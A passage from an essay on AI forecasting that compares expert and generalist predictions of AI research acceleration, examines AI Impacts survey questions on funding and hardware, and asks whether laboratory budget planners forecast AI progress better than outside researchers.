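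Technical experts mostly underestimated the size of this change. METR's March 2025 paper on time horizons had described the mechanism correctly, predicting substantial automation of AI research once agents could handle tasks of tens of hours. Yet Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration in 2026, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. That question is still open, but the experts' forecast again looks better than the generalists'. If METR's estimate is right, those who expected little acceleration this year misjudged how useful AI is in research,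 a subject well within their field.

### Who knows the budget?

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on how much they think each input matters. It asked them to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the funding, half the researcher effort or half the work on training data. For hardware, in the 2016 survey, it asked them to suppose that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, about half as far on a logarithmic scale.

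The answers are beliefs about how the past might have gone, which nobody can test, and they are hard to compare because the two hypothetical changes differ in size. Halving every budget leaves a laboratory with half as much compute at the end of the decade, while the smaller fall in prices leaves it with a quarter as much per dollar. If compute grew fourfold a year, it doubled 20 times in ten years. The budget cut removes one of those doublings and the price change removes two. If progress is proportional to the number of doublings, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the losses are 5 and 10 percent. A researcher who thinks half the funding would have meant half the progress must believe that money does much more than buy compute, or be reasoning in simple proportions. The answers can show that researchers consider funding and hardware important, but not that they know how either will change.

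One reply to the common view is that some researchers do have expertise in money and hardware. At large laboratories, senior researchers plan training runs, divide chips between experiments and products, and argue for next year's budget. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The spending forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used came from inside OpenAI.

This is a good objection to a claim about all researchers, but it applies to few of the people who answer surveys. AI Impacts contacts people who have published at major conferences, and a doctoral student or a professor with a few dozen chips cannot see a company's orders. A survey could test whether inside knowledge helps by recording which respondents take part in compute planning and scoring their forecasts separately. If the planners gave much more accurate arrival dates but were no better at predicting the results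 of experiments, ignorance of budgets would be a cause of the others' errors.

People who plan a laboratory's budget also can't foresee everything that will change it. Amodei knows what Anthropic has ordered but not what its customers will pay two years from now. Nobody planning OpenAI's training runs in the spring of 2026 could have scheduled the August pause, because the incident that caused it hadn't happened yet. Full access to a laboratory's information doesn't guarantee a correct judgment of its current models either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company about models from July, finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

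A laboratory's planners probably have the greatest advantage over outside forecasters for the next one to two years, the time it takes to build a data center, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use in that time. For a date ten years away, the planners have no orders to consult and have to guess at investment much as everyone else does.
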